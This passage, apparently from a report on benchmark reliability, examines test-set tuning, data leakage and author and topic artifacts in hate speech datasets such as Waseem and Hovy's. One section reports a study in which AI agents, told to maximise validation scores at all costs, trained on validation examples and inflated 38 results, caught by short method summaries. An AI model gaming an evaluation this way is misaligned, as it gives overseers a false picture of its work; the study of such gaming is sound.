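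Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet one. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and models that scored higher on the old test sets lost less. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and each extra point on ImageNet to about 1.1. If a decade of research had severely overfitted the old test images, the latest models should have lost the most.

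Recht and colleagues illustrate how harder images alone could produce such a pattern. They give each model a skill s and let the difficulty of the images follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A model's accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the quantity inside Φ falls by the same amount for every model. The published CIFAR-10 scores fit this remarkably well:

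| CIFAR-10 model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop inside Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| Cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |

The best model lost fewer points mainly because it was close to 100 percent, so the smaller drops are weak evidence that newer models cope better with unfamiliar images. But if its lead had come from tuning on the test set, it would have lost more than the weakest model on the difficulty scale, and it did not. The ImageNet result is slightly less clear, because the drop inside Φ is 0.31 for AlexNet, a 2012 model, and 0.36 for the model with the highest old score. The difference could mean about 1.5 points of extra loss for the top model, which is not far beyond sampling error.

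Stable rankings also don't rule out overfitting. If tuning had raised every model's score by the same amount, the order would have stayed the same and the drop in accuracy would have looked like the effect of harder images. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude this.

Their best evidence for distribution shift comes from varying how they chose the ImageNet images. Each candidate image has a selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who picked it as an example of its class. When the team matched the selection frequencies of the original images, accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points. It fell by only 3.2 points on images that at least 70 percent of workers had picked, and rose by 2.1 points on the most frequently picked images. All three sets came from the same candidates and had correct labels, yet the choice of threshold changed accuracy by about 14 points.

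Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that part of the drop came from a statistical error in matching the new images to the old ones. An unclear Flickr image that ten workers happened to pick could pass for an equally clear match to an ImageNet image. When 40 new workers judged each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the old images and 80.7 percent for the new ones, which had previously looked slightly easier. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

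Anyone who rebuilds a hate speech test set faces a worse version of this problem, because hate is rare and raters are few. Suppose three raters, each right 90 percent of the time, label posts by majority vote. If a keyword search produces a pool with 30 percent hate, about 6 percent of the posts they label hateful will be harmless. If the new pool is a random sample with 3 percent hate, about 48 percent of the posts they label hateful will be harmless. The raters and instructions are the same in both cases, but every classifier would score much worse on the second set, and a reader might blame the drop on overfitting.

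The image results are therefore better evidence for including many systems in an audit than for optimism about small benchmarks. The original test sets, with 10,000 images in 10 classes for CIFAR-10 and 50,000 images in 1,000 classes for ImageNet, were also harder to overfit than 1,000 posts with two labels. Recht and colleagues call for the same experiment on language tasks.

### Tuning 36,000 models on the test set

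Both audits checked for overfitting after the fact, when the amount of tuning was unknown. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, published in October 2026, researchers at Delft University of Technology did the tuning themselves. They used two image benchmarks and three language tasks much closer in size to moderation data. RTE tests whether one sentence follows from another, MRPC whether two sentences mean the same thing, and CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. All three language tasks have two labels.

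The official test labels for these tasks are secret, so researchers usually report scores on the public development set. Many also tune on it. The published procedure for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is to use the settings that do best on the development set. The procedure for its successor, RoBERTa, uses the same data to pick the best version and to report its scores. Both models later became common starting points for moderation classifiers.

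The Delft researchers pooled the labelled examples for each benchmark and repeated the following steps 30 times for each of eight models. They drew a training set from the pool with replacement, which leaves out about 37 percent of the examples, and split these unused examples equally between a validation set and a test set. They then trained the model with 30 random configurations of settings such as the learning rate and the number of training rounds. From these 30 trained versions, they picked the one with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, and compared their test scores. This produced 7,200 trained models per benchmark, or 36,000 across the five benchmarks.

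The difference in test score between the model picked on the test set and the one picked on the validation set is a fair estimate of the false gain. The two sets are the same size and come from the same pool, so neither way of picking should find better models on average, and any advantage on the test set comes from having used it to pick the model.

| Benchmark | Examples in pool | Test examples | Average gain | Range over eight models |
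|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,767 | 509 | 1.8 points | 1.26 to 2.81 |
| MRPC | 4,076 | 750 | 1.3 points | 0.99 to 1.58 |
| CoLA | 9,594 | 1,763 | 0.6 points | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 736 | 1.1 points | 0.72 to 1.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 11,040 | 0.1 points | 0.08 to 0.18 |

All 40 combinations of model and benchmark showed a gain from tuning on the test set. The gain was statistically detectable on the language tasks with at most three configurations to choose from, while CIFAR-10 needed about 15. For CIFAR-10, the researchers could also check the gain on the 2,000 new images from the Berkeley and MIT team. It disappeared there, with validation-tuned models averaging 86.16 percent and test-tuned models 86.12 percent.

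In 35 of the 40 combinations, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation of the model's score across repetitions. The Delft researchers take this as a sign that the effect is mild. It is mild for a single comparison, but tuning on the test set biases scores upward, unlike random variation, which can move them either way. A gain of 1.3 points can decide which system ranks first when the leading systems are less than a point apart.

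These results allow a rough estimate for moderation data. On the three language tasks, the average gain was between 0.7 and just under 1.0 standard errors of the test score. At 85 percent accuracy on 1,000 posts, where the standard error is 1.1 points, choosing among 30 configurations would add about 0.8 to 1.1 points. That is less than half the 2.3 points expected if the 30 systems were equally good and had independent chance errors. Macro F1 would rise more, since its standard error is about 2.1 points in the earlier example with 100 hateful posts among 1,000, which suggests a false gain of 1.4 to 2 points.

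Noisy labels probably make this worse. If raters labeled an ambiguous post more or less at random, a classifier can match the label only by luck, and choosing the highest-scoring configuration favors lucky matches. None of the five benchmarks varied the amount of label noise, so the size of this effect is unknown.

More surprisingly, the rankings barely changed when the researchers tuned all eight models on the test set instead of the validation set. On three of the five benchmarks, the order of the average scores stayed the same. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of adjacent models swapped places in each ranking, but the models in each pair were too close to distinguish anyway. Each benchmark kept the same top model. Tuning on the test set raised all scores by similar amounts, and a comparison of old and new rankings cannot detect such a uniform gain.

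These rankings are based on averages over 30 random splits, whereas a published leaderboard has only one test set. Within a single split of the language tasks, tuning all models on the test set instead of the validation set reversed the order of 2.0 to 3.6 of the 28 model pairs on average. Drawing a different split reversed 4.0 to 7.2 pairs without test tuning. Which examples were in the test set therefore affected the ranking about twice as much as tuning did. The models' scores were also further apart than those of the top entries on a mature benchmark usually are, with nearly 15 points between first and last on RTE.

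The experiment is also a mild test of tuning, because it tried only 30 random configurations and none built on earlier scores. A researcher who studies the errors, adjusts the word list and tries again gets more information from the test set. The Delft researchers note that methods that learn from earlier results could produce larger gains. When they trained models directly on the test examples, accuracy on the language tasks reached 98.9 to 100 percent. Ordinary tuning raised accuracy by less than a tenth as much.

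### One test-tuned model among honest ones

Tuning on the test set preserves model rankings only if every model is tuned that way. When the Delft researchers tuned one model at a time on the test set and the other seven on validation data, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one other model. On the three language tasks, 14 of 24 did. BERT rose two places on both RTE and MRPC without any real improvement.

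*An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* (Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 leaderboards that rank models by how well they predict properties of drug molecules, such as absorption and toxicity. The test sets are public, including the correct answers. The team built two versions of its own model. For the first, they chose the input features and then the settings by cross-validation on the training data, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and scoring on the rest. For the second, they ran the same two searches on the test data. The version tuned on the test data had substantially better scores and leaderboard positions.

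Choosing features gives a search more freedom than choosing a learning rate. Koleiev and colleagues added groups of molecular features one at a time, keeping whichever group helped most, so each step depended on the scores from the last. A moderation team runs a similar search when it adds word lists, author information and emoji counts one by one. The Delft experiment, which tried 30 random configurations, probably understates how much such a team could raise its score on a test set it can see.

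The same audit also shows that readers can learn little from a leaderboard about how its entries got their scores. Ten models accounted for the top three places on all 22 leaderboards. Only three ran from their public code, reproduced their published results and passed the checks for leakage and improper tuning. Three others had direct or indirect data leakage. The auditors' own model competes on these leaderboards, so they had a stake in the outcome, but the contrast between that model's two versions doesn't depend on their judgement of rivals.

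A hate speech ranking assembled from published papers can easily mix teams that used a validation set with teams that kept whichever training round scored best on the test posts. If a team from the second group leads one from the first by one point on 1,000 posts, that tuning alone could account for the lead.

### AI agents that improve models against a benchmark

AI agents now use test sets, as human researchers and random search do. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon published *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, in which agents based on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus developed the models. An agent edited a training program, trained a model, received its score on a validation set and tried again, for up to several hundred rounds. The validation set therefore served as a reused test set. The researchers also kept back a holdout of the same size, which the agent never saw.

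Across eight tasks, including sentiment in film reviews, validation and holdout scores stayed close. The agents did as well when they learned only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far. With that limited feedback, final validation and holdout scores on the five classification tasks differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points.

The researchers also tested whether the agents had found good methods or had merely exploited quirks of the validation set. Another agent summarised each successful method in at most 32 tokens (word fragments), and a fresh agent tried to rebuild the model from that summary and the training data. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model's validation score was no more than 5 percent below the original's. A summary that short carries little information about the validation examples, so most of the improvement must have come from the method.

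Every validation set in these runs had at least 5,000 examples, except in the language modelling task, which used five million tokens. The researchers' statistical guarantee is weaker for smaller sets. If an image classifier scores 94 percent on 5,000 images after seven improvements in 50 attempts, its true accuracy could be up to 2.5 points lower. For a moderation filter that scores 85 percent on 1,000 posts, the same formula allows a gap of about 8.5 points. The actual gap would probably be much smaller, but nobody ran the agents on a set of that size under normal conditions.

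The researchers did use small sets in a deliberate stress test, in which the agents could open the validation files and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. They shrank several validation sets, including those for a gene task (to 1,000 examples) and CIFAR-10 (to 200), and mislabelled 8 percent of the first and 10 percent of the second. Of 102 successive best models across the eight tasks, 38 had validation scores more than 10 percent better than their holdout scores, because the agents had trained on the validation examples. Summaries of up to 128 tokens were enough to detect this. A fresh agent working from them without the validation data failed to reproduce any of the 38 inflated results. It also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64.

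The researchers changed the instructions, the access to examples and often the test set's size and label noise together, so the stress test cannot isolate the effect of a small, noisy test set. The agents' method clearly required access to the examples. An agent given a hate speech dataset with its test labels and told to raise the test score would be working under much the same conditions.

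## The Waseem and Hovy Twitter dataset: why reported scores were too high

In 2017 and 2018, two groups of hate speech researchers let test examples into their classifiers' training data, apparently by accident. Both reported F1 scores of at least 93 percent on the Waseem and Hovy Twitter dataset, the best published results on it at the time.

To build the dataset described in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016), Waseem and Hovy first searched Twitter by hand for slurs and other terms used about minorities, and noted which terms and prolific users came up in the hateful results. They then ran 17 queries over two months, including "feminazi", "islam terrorism" and "MKR", short for the Australian cooking show My Kitchen Rules, whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. The queries returned 136,052 tweets, and they labelled 16,914 of them using eleven criteria.

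| Label | Tweets | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist | 3,383 | 613 |
| Racist | 1,972 | 9 |
| Neither | 11,559 | 614 |

An outside annotator reviewed the labels. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But a reviewer who sees the existing labels will probably agree with them more often than one who labels the tweets from scratch.

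Waseem and Hovy published only the tweets' IDs and labels, so other researchers have to download the text from Twitter. The dataset shrinks as users delete tweets or Twitter suspends accounts. Klubička and Fernández (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, could get 16,172 tweets in May 2017. By late 2018, another team could get only 14,949. Scores from different years therefore come from slightly different test tweets.

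Waseem and Hovy's own classifier, a logistic regression on sequences of up to four characters, had an F1 score of 73.9. Klubička and Fernández rebuilt it from the published description and got 71.

### Word features learned from the test tweets

*Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Tweets* (Badjatiya et al., 2017) reported an F1 score of 93.0, about 18 points higher than its result for Waseem and Hovy's method. First, a neural network was trained to classify tweets as racist, sexist or neither. During training, it learned an embedding, a list of 200 numbers, for each word. The second stage kept only the embeddings, averaged those of the words in each tweet, and trained a set of decision trees to predict the label from the average.

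Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, read the published code and found that the first stage trained a network on the whole dataset, including the labels of the test tweets. Only the second stage, which trained decision trees, held the test tweets out. Suppose a rare surname occurs in just one tweet, which is labelled "sexist" and ends up in the test set. The first stage adjusts that name's embedding until it helps to predict "sexist". The decision trees never train on that tweet, but they have learned from other tweets to associate such embeddings with "sexist", so they label it correctly.

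The original results contained a hint of this. The neural network alone scored 80.4, and a simple classifier using weighted word counts scored 81.6. The decision trees scored 93.0 using averaged embeddings, even though averaging discards the order of the words.

Yin and Zubiaga mention that another group had failed to reproduce the result, but Arango and colleagues got a macro F1 of 93.1 by following the published code. When they learned the embeddings from the training tweets alone, macro F1 fell to 73.1, and the system missed more than half of the sexist tweets, up from one in eight.

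Badjatiya and colleagues weighted each class by its size when averaging, and the corrected score calculated that way is 80.7. (Arango and colleagues call this a micro average, but in a true micro average precision, recall and F1 would be equal, and theirs are not.) The word-count classifier scored 81.6 in the original paper. The two scores are not for exactly the same tweets, but the system's reported 11-point lead over word counts has disappeared.

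### Copies of the same tweet in the training and test sets

In *Deep Learning for Detecting Cyberbullying Across Multiple Social Media Platforms*, Agrawal and Awekar (2018) included each hateful post three times because such posts were scarce. F1 rose steeply on all three of their datasets. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, it rose from 70–76 to 93–96 for racism and from 59–65 to 90–93 for sexism, with the ranges reflecting different initial word embeddings. The largest gain was on posts from the question site Formspring, where only 825 posts counted as bullying and F1 rose from at most 51 to at least 90.

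Agrawal and Awekar write that they copied posts in the training data. According to Arango and colleagues, Agrawal and Awekar's code copies posts in the whole dataset before splitting it, so test tweets also end up in the training set.

Arango and colleagues work out how far a classifier could get on the copies alone. Suppose that half of the tweets are hateful after the tripling, and that a random 15 percent of all tweets go into the test set. The probability that a given hateful tweet has copies in both sets is

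$$3(0.15)(0.85)^2 + 3(0.15)^2(0.85) \approx 0.38$$

The first term covers one copy in the test set and two in the training set, and the second covers the reverse. A trivial classifier that does no language analysis could then label a test tweet hateful if the training set contains an exact copy of it, and harmless otherwise. It never flags a harmless tweet, so its precision on hateful tweets is 100 percent. Arango and colleagues take its recall to be 38 percent, which gives an F1 of 55 percent. For harmless tweets, recall is 100 percent and precision is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.31), or about 62 percent, which gives an F1 of 76 percent. The average of the two F1 scores is 66 percent.

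This calculation greatly understates the problem. The 38 percent is a share of all hateful tweets, and 61 percent of hateful tweets have all three copies in the training set, where they don't affect the test score. Recall should count only the copies in the test set. For each of those, the probability that at least one of the other two copies is in the training set is 1 − 0.15², or 98 percent. The trivial classifier would therefore reach an F1 of about 99 percent. Arango and colleagues got 94.5 when they ran Agrawal and Awekar's procedure unchanged, so the neural network did worse than a classifier that only looks up copies.

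They then split the tweets first and made copies only in the training set:

| F1 score | Badjatiya, original | Badjatiya, corrected | Agrawal, original | Agrawal, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 96.1 | 88.1 | 93.4 | 88.3 |
| Racist | 94.0 | 70.2 | 95.4 | 75.0 |
| Sexist | 89.3 | 60.9 | 94.6 | 75.5 |
| Macro average | 93.1 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 |
| Weighted by class size | 94.6 | 80.7 | 94.4 | 84.3 |

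Leaked copies explain most of the 15-point fall in Agrawal and Awekar's macro F1, but roughly 3 points come from the changed mix of tweets in the test set. Tripling the hateful tweets before the split raises their share of the test set from about a third to nearly three fifths, which raises precision. Tripling only the hateful test tweets would raise the corrected system's macro F1 from 79.6 to about 83 if its error rates stayed the same.

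In Agrawal and Awekar's own experiments, a support vector machine using single words scored 77.2 on racism and 75.8 on sexism, above the corrected neural network's 75.0 and 75.5. The network's original advantage over this much simpler method came from the leak, as it did for Badjatiya and colleagues' system.

Repeating an experiment does not necessarily expose this kind of error, because anyone who follows the same procedure will repeat its mistakes. *Cyberbullying Detection in Social Networks Using Deep Learning Based Models* (Dadvar and Eckert, 2018) is a reproducibility study of these methods, and Arango and colleagues list it among the papers reporting F1 scores above 93 percent. Two years after the correction, *A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing* (2021) still lists the inflated score of 93 for Badjatiya and colleagues.

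### Two accounts that wrote most of the hateful tweets

Even the corrected scores are weak evidence of how well the classifiers recognise hate speech, because a few people wrote most of the hateful tweets. Klubička and Fernández reported this a year before Arango and colleagues. Of the tweets they could still download, one user had written 1,927 of the 1,942 racist ones, and two others had written 1,320 and 964 of the 3,126 sexist ones. These three users wrote 83 percent of the hateful tweets. Arango and colleagues found that the two most prolific users wrote 65 percent.

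A classifier that sees only text can still recognise an author by topic and style. Most of the "racist" tweets are about Islam, because their main author wrote about little else. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) lists the most prolific "sexist" account as "Yes You're Sexist", a name that suggests its owner was quoting sexist tweets to criticise them. Klubička and Fernández found the retweet marker "RT" in about 30 percent of the hateful tweets, and noticed that some of the people retweeting were objecting to the hate they quoted. Waseem and Hovy found that "not" and "sexist" are the two most frequent words in the sexist tweets, so a classifier may have learned to spot quotes from people saying they are not sexist.

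Arango and colleagues imagine a rule that recognises only the top two accounts. It labels all tweets from one as racist, all tweets from the other as sexist, and everything else as harmless. The first account wrote 96 percent of the racist tweets and the second wrote 44 percent of the sexist ones, which gives these scores:

| Class | Share of tweets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
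| Racist | 12% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sexist | 20% | 100% | 44% | 61% |
| Neither | 68% | 85% | 100% | 92% |

Arango and colleagues report an F1 of 87 percent for this rule, averaged across classes and weighted by class size. The macro F1, which weights the classes equally, is 84 percent. The rule scores higher than both corrected neural networks on either average, although it does not use the tweet's text.

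Arango and colleagues tested how much the real classifiers depended on known authors by splitting the dataset so that no user had tweets in both the training and test sets. They made three such splits and merged the racist and sexist classes into one. The average macro F1 was 43.9 for Badjatiya and colleagues' method and 34.9 for Agrawal and Awekar's. A program that flags nothing would average 32 on the same splits.

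Part of this collapse comes from the higher share of hateful tweets in the test sets. In two of the three splits, 59 and 66 percent of the test tweets are hateful, compared with 27 percent of the training tweets. If a third of the test tweets were hateful, as in the dataset overall, the same error rates would give macro F1 scores of roughly 52 and 43. Recall, which does not depend on this share, was still very low. The two methods caught 15.4 and 3.5 percent of the hateful tweets by unfamiliar authors, whereas with familiar authors they had caught between 48 and 81 percent of each hateful class.

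The splits also changed the subject matter. The main racist account was always in the training set, so most of the hateful test tweets were sexist. In one split, almost all of them came from the account "Yes You're Sexist", so a classifier trained largely on anti-Muslim tweets had to recognise sexist tweets collected by a single account. The experiment is good evidence of an author artifact, but it doesn't show how many points the artifact added to the reported scores.

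### Limiting the number of tweets per user

Arango and colleagues also trained both systems on the whole dataset and tested them on 9,000 tweets from HatEval, a 2019 contest on detecting hate against immigrants and women. The two systems had macro F1 scores of 47.5 and 47.2. The HatEval tweets have different authors, topics and labellers, so these scores reflect both distribution shift and the artifacts in the training data.

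They then tried to repair the training data. Allowing each user at most 250 tweets per class left 5,576 tweets, 1,490 of them hateful. To these they added 1,430 hateful tweets from a dataset that Davidson and colleagues had published in 2017. Training on this new set changed the HatEval results as follows:

| Method | Training data | Hateful tweets caught | Harmless tweets let through | F1, hateful | Macro F1 |
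|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badjatiya | Original | 12.5% | 95.9% | 21.1 | 47.5 |
| Badjatiya | Repaired | 64.4% | 42.4% | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| Agrawal | Original | 13.2% | 93.5% | 21.6 | 47.2 |
| Agrawal | Repaired | 87.3% | 32.5% | 62.3 | 54.1 |

Arango and colleagues emphasise the rise in F1 for hateful tweets, from 21 to 53 for one system and from 22 to 62 for the other. But a program that flagged every HatEval tweet would score 59. Both systems flag far more tweets after training on the repaired data, probably in part because 42 percent of that data is hateful, up from 32 percent. A fairer measure is the average of the share of hateful tweets caught and the share of harmless tweets let through, which is 50 percent for random guessing. By this measure, Agrawal and Awekar's method became better at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones, rising from 53.3 to 59.9 percent, while Badjatiya and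 colleagues' method became slightly worse, falling from 54.2 to 53.4 percent. The experiment does not separate the effect of limiting the tweets per user from the effect of adding tweets.

Within the repaired dataset, macro F1 was 78.4 and 75.8 even with no shared users. The repair may have inflated these figures by introducing a new artifact. The tweets taken from Davidson and colleagues' dataset are all hateful and make up half of the hateful class. A classifier that learned to recognise that dataset's vocabulary would label those tweets correctly without having to detect hate speech.

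### Sport words as evidence of hate

The search queries also skewed the dataset toward particular topics. Waseem and Hovy noted that many of the sexist tweets came from viewers of My Kitchen Rules, and Klubička and Fernández found the show's hashtag or account name in 13.6 percent of them. Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word occurs in abusive tweets than expected by chance. The top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", because the dataset contains many sexist tweets about female football commentators. In a Twitter dataset collected almost at random, nearly all the top ten were swear words or insults.

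Wiegand and colleagues then trained a standard text classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70 percent of them as abusive. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5 percent were abusive, so at least 13 of every 14 flags were false alarms.

Wiegand and colleagues also measured how much these words contribute to the score on the original dataset. With all words available, the classifier had a macro F1 of 80.5. Removing 25 topic words that had no obvious connection with abuse lowered it to 74.7, and removing the 17 search queries instead lowered it to 76.3. The topic words are the clearer test because the queries include slurs, which are real evidence of abuse. The 5.8-point drop from removing the topic words is probably less than the full effect, since they were chosen from only the 100 most predictive words.

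To find out whether the method of collection was to blame, they ran the same classifier on six datasets. The builders of three of them had started from a random sample and added posts that were likely to be abusive, for instance from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. The other three had selected posts by topic or search term. For each dataset, Wiegand and colleagues also counted how many of the abusive posts contain a word from a list of abusive words:

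| Source | Posts | Sampling | Abusive posts with an abusive word | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 312,737 | Boosted random | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Twitter | 59,357 | Boosted random | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Various | 1,525 | Boosted random | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Various | 3,438 | By topic | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Twitter (Waseem and Hovy) | 16,165 | By topic | 44.4% | 80.5 |
| Facebook | 15,000 | By topic | 32.7% | 70.4 |

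Abuse without abusive words is harder to detect, so scores generally fall as such posts become more common. Waseem and Hovy's dataset is the exception, with a score about 9 points higher than those of its neighbours in the table. Wiegand and colleagues attribute the higher score to artifacts in the dataset, and the advantage disappeared when they trained on one dataset and tested on another.

Comparing six datasets from different platforms can't isolate the effect of sampling. Razo and Kübler (2020) therefore drew both kinds of sample from the same source in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*. On Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was 65.6 with boosted random sampling and 52.0 with topic sampling. On Civil Comments, the scores were 33.7 and 28.9. Topic sampling made the task harder on both platforms, as Wiegand and colleagues had found, but the platform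 affected the scores more.

Razo and Kübler also tried sampling only comments that mentioned "Trump", and F1 rose from 28.9 to 38.9. Abusive comments were more common in this sample, which may explain some of the rise. But the rise also fits the idea that a narrow subject makes a dataset easier, as the focus on cooking contestants and football commentators seems to have done for Waseem and Hovy's.

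### Why none of this measures adaptive overfitting

Arango and colleagues use "overfitting" for both the errors in the code and the dependence on a few users, but the causes differ. Data leakage explains the falls from 93.1 to 73.1 and from 94.5 to 79.6, apart from the few points due to the changed mix of tweets. Dataset artifacts cause the poor results on unfamiliar authors and the false alarms about football. Artifacts and distribution shift both affect the HatEval results. Contamination does not arise in these experiments, and the drops are too large and consistent to be chance.

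None of these studies collected new tweets from the same source, so none could measure adaptive overfitting. Arango and colleagues kept the original teams' settings, so the corrected scores still include any gain from tuning on these tweets. Both teams had compared alternatives on the same data. Badjatiya and colleagues list results for 17 methods, and Agrawal and Awekar tried duplicating tweets different numbers of times.

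The false gain from such comparisons was probably small. Cross-validation scores every tweet once, so with about 15,000 tweets and 82 percent accuracy, the standard error is 0.3 points. In the Delft experiments on language tasks, choosing among 30 configurations on the test set added at most about one standard error. The uncertainty here is larger because three accounts wrote most of the hateful tweets. But even a false gain of several times 0.3 points would be far smaller than the 15 to 20 points lost when Arango and colleagues corrected the code.

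## Training on one hate speech dataset and testing on another

In a cross-dataset test, Arango and colleagues took classifiers trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, ran them on tweets from HatEval, and got a macro F1 of about 47. A classifier's home score is its result on test posts from the dataset it was trained on, and its away score is its result on another dataset without further training.

In *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*, Karan and Šnajder ran an early test of this kind with simple classifiers and nine datasets. The classifiers failed to generalise, and having at least some training posts from the dataset used for testing proved important. Later studies also found large drops in performance, but the size of the drop depends heavily on choices the researcher makes before training.

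### Merging the labels

Two datasets seldom have the same labels, so researchers usually merge the labels into two classes, hateful (or abusive) and harmless. Those who use Davidson and colleagues' dataset, for example, have to decide what to do with the 19,190 tweets labelled as offensive, which far outnumber the 1,430 labelled as hate speech and the 4,163 labelled as neither.

*All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) counted tweets labelled offensive but not hateful as harmless, while *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck, 2019) counted them as abusive. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) left them out. *Empirical Evaluation of Public Hatespeech Datasets* (Jaf and Barakat, 2024) apparently left them out too, and it also cut the harmless tweets to the same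 number as the hateful ones.

| Study | Offensive tweets | Share of tweets in the hateful or abusive class |
|---|---|---|
| Gröndahl and colleagues | Harmless | 6% |
| Swamy and colleagues | Abusive | 83% |
| Antypas and Camacho-Collados | Left out | 25% |
| Jaf and Barakat | Left out | 50% |

(The 77 percent that Swamy and colleagues report is the share of the offensive tweets alone.) A classifier that flags every crude joke would do well under one of these rules and badly under another.

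Merging labels can also raise a score when the classifier has hardly changed. By the time Swamy and colleagues downloaded Waseem and Hovy's dataset, only 17 of its 1,972 racist tweets were still available. BERT's macro F1 on the dataset was 58.4 with three labels and 87.6 with two. The test set was a fifth of the data, so it had about three racist tweets. If BERT got all three wrong, its F1 for racism was zero, and the other two classes must have averaged 87.6 to give 58.4 overall. The 29-point rise therefore probably came from no longer scoring those three tweets as a separate class.

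Datasets may also share tweets. Waseem created a second dataset by extending an earlier one, and a later dataset on sexism contains some of the same tweets with new labels, so training on one and testing on another could put the same tweets in both the training and test sets. Antypas and Camacho-Collados removed near-duplicates for this reason.

### The main experiments

Gröndahl and colleagues compared four kinds of two-class model. Two were simple: a logistic regression and a small neural network, both using short character sequences. The other two were an LSTM, a network that reads a post word by word, and a CNN+GRU, which combines two types of network and had beaten earlier models on six datasets. Before any cross-dataset testing, they retrained each model on each of four datasets and measured its macro F1 at home:

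| Model | Wikipedia attacks | Davidson | Waseem and Hovy | Refugees and Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86 | 63 | 82 | 85 |
| Small neural network | 86 | 63 | 81 | 85 |
| CNN+GRU | 87 | 70 | 83 | 81 |
| LSTM | 85 | 64 | 78 | 79 |

The CNN+GRU averages 80 and logistic regression 79. The CNN+GRU scores clearly higher only on Davidson's tweets, and it scores 4 points lower on the last dataset, which has only 414 hateful tweets. Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that a model's architecture matters less than the type of data and the labelling criteria.

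They then took classifiers trained on the datasets from their original papers and tested each one on the other three test sets. Scores fell from 70 to 86 on the classifiers' own test sets to between 11 and 51 on the others. If the test sets have the same mix as the full datasets, 12 of the 18 scores on the other test sets are no better than a program would get by flagging nothing. On Wikipedia comments, the CNN+GRU scored 11 to 14, which is only possible if it flagged more than four fifths of the harmless comments.

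Swamy and colleagues used BERT and four Twitter datasets, including 99,996 tweets from Founta and colleagues and the 14,100 tweets of OLID, a dataset of offensive language. These are the macro F1 scores, with home scores in bold:

| Trained on | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | **87.6** | 53.0 | 58.2 | 59.8 |
| Davidson | 69.3 | **93.5** | 91.6 | 68.5 |
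| Founta | 60.5 | 75.6 | **93.4** | 74.5 |
| OLID | 62.7 | 73.1 | 91.6 | **77.4** |

Yin and Zubiaga summarise these results as drops of 2 to 30 points, but along the rows the drops range from 2 to 35 points. The one exception is the classifier trained on OLID, which scores 14 points higher on Founta's tweets than on OLID's own.

That rise makes sense if Founta's tweets are easier to classify. *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks* (Kulkarni, Masud and colleagues, 2023) compared the word frequencies of two classes using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the frequencies are identical. The divergence was 0.319 between hateful and normal tweets in Founta's dataset but only 0.115 between offensive and harmless tweets in OLID.

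Reading down a column avoids this problem, because every classifier in a column is tested on the same tweets. On Founta's tweets, the classifier trained on OLID scores only 2 points below the one trained on Founta's data. On Davidson's tweets, the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data scores 41 points below the one trained on Davidson's data. Most summaries quote drops measured along a row, which combine the effect of training on a different dataset with the difficulty of the new test set.

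In a larger study, *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models ...*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) standardised the labels of nine English datasets and analysed 1,698 two-class classifiers. These were built with BERT, its smaller variant ALBERT, fastText (a fast model based on word embeddings) and support vector machines. They then trained another model to predict how well each classifier would do, to find which features mattered. A classifier had to score well on its own dataset to score well on a new one. The training and target labels and the share of unfamiliar words in the new dataset mattered just as much. Classifiers trained on broad labels such as "toxic", "abusive" and "offensive" generalised better than those trained on "hate speech".

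Jaf and Barakat trained BERT on each of ten datasets and tested each version on the other nine. Each version had an F1 between 70 and 93 on its own dataset, but its average on the other nine was between 36 and 66. They had balanced the classes, so random guessing would score 50, and 30 of the 90 cross-dataset scores are lower than that. Many of the classifiers that scored below 50 probably gave nearly every post the same label, which scores 33.

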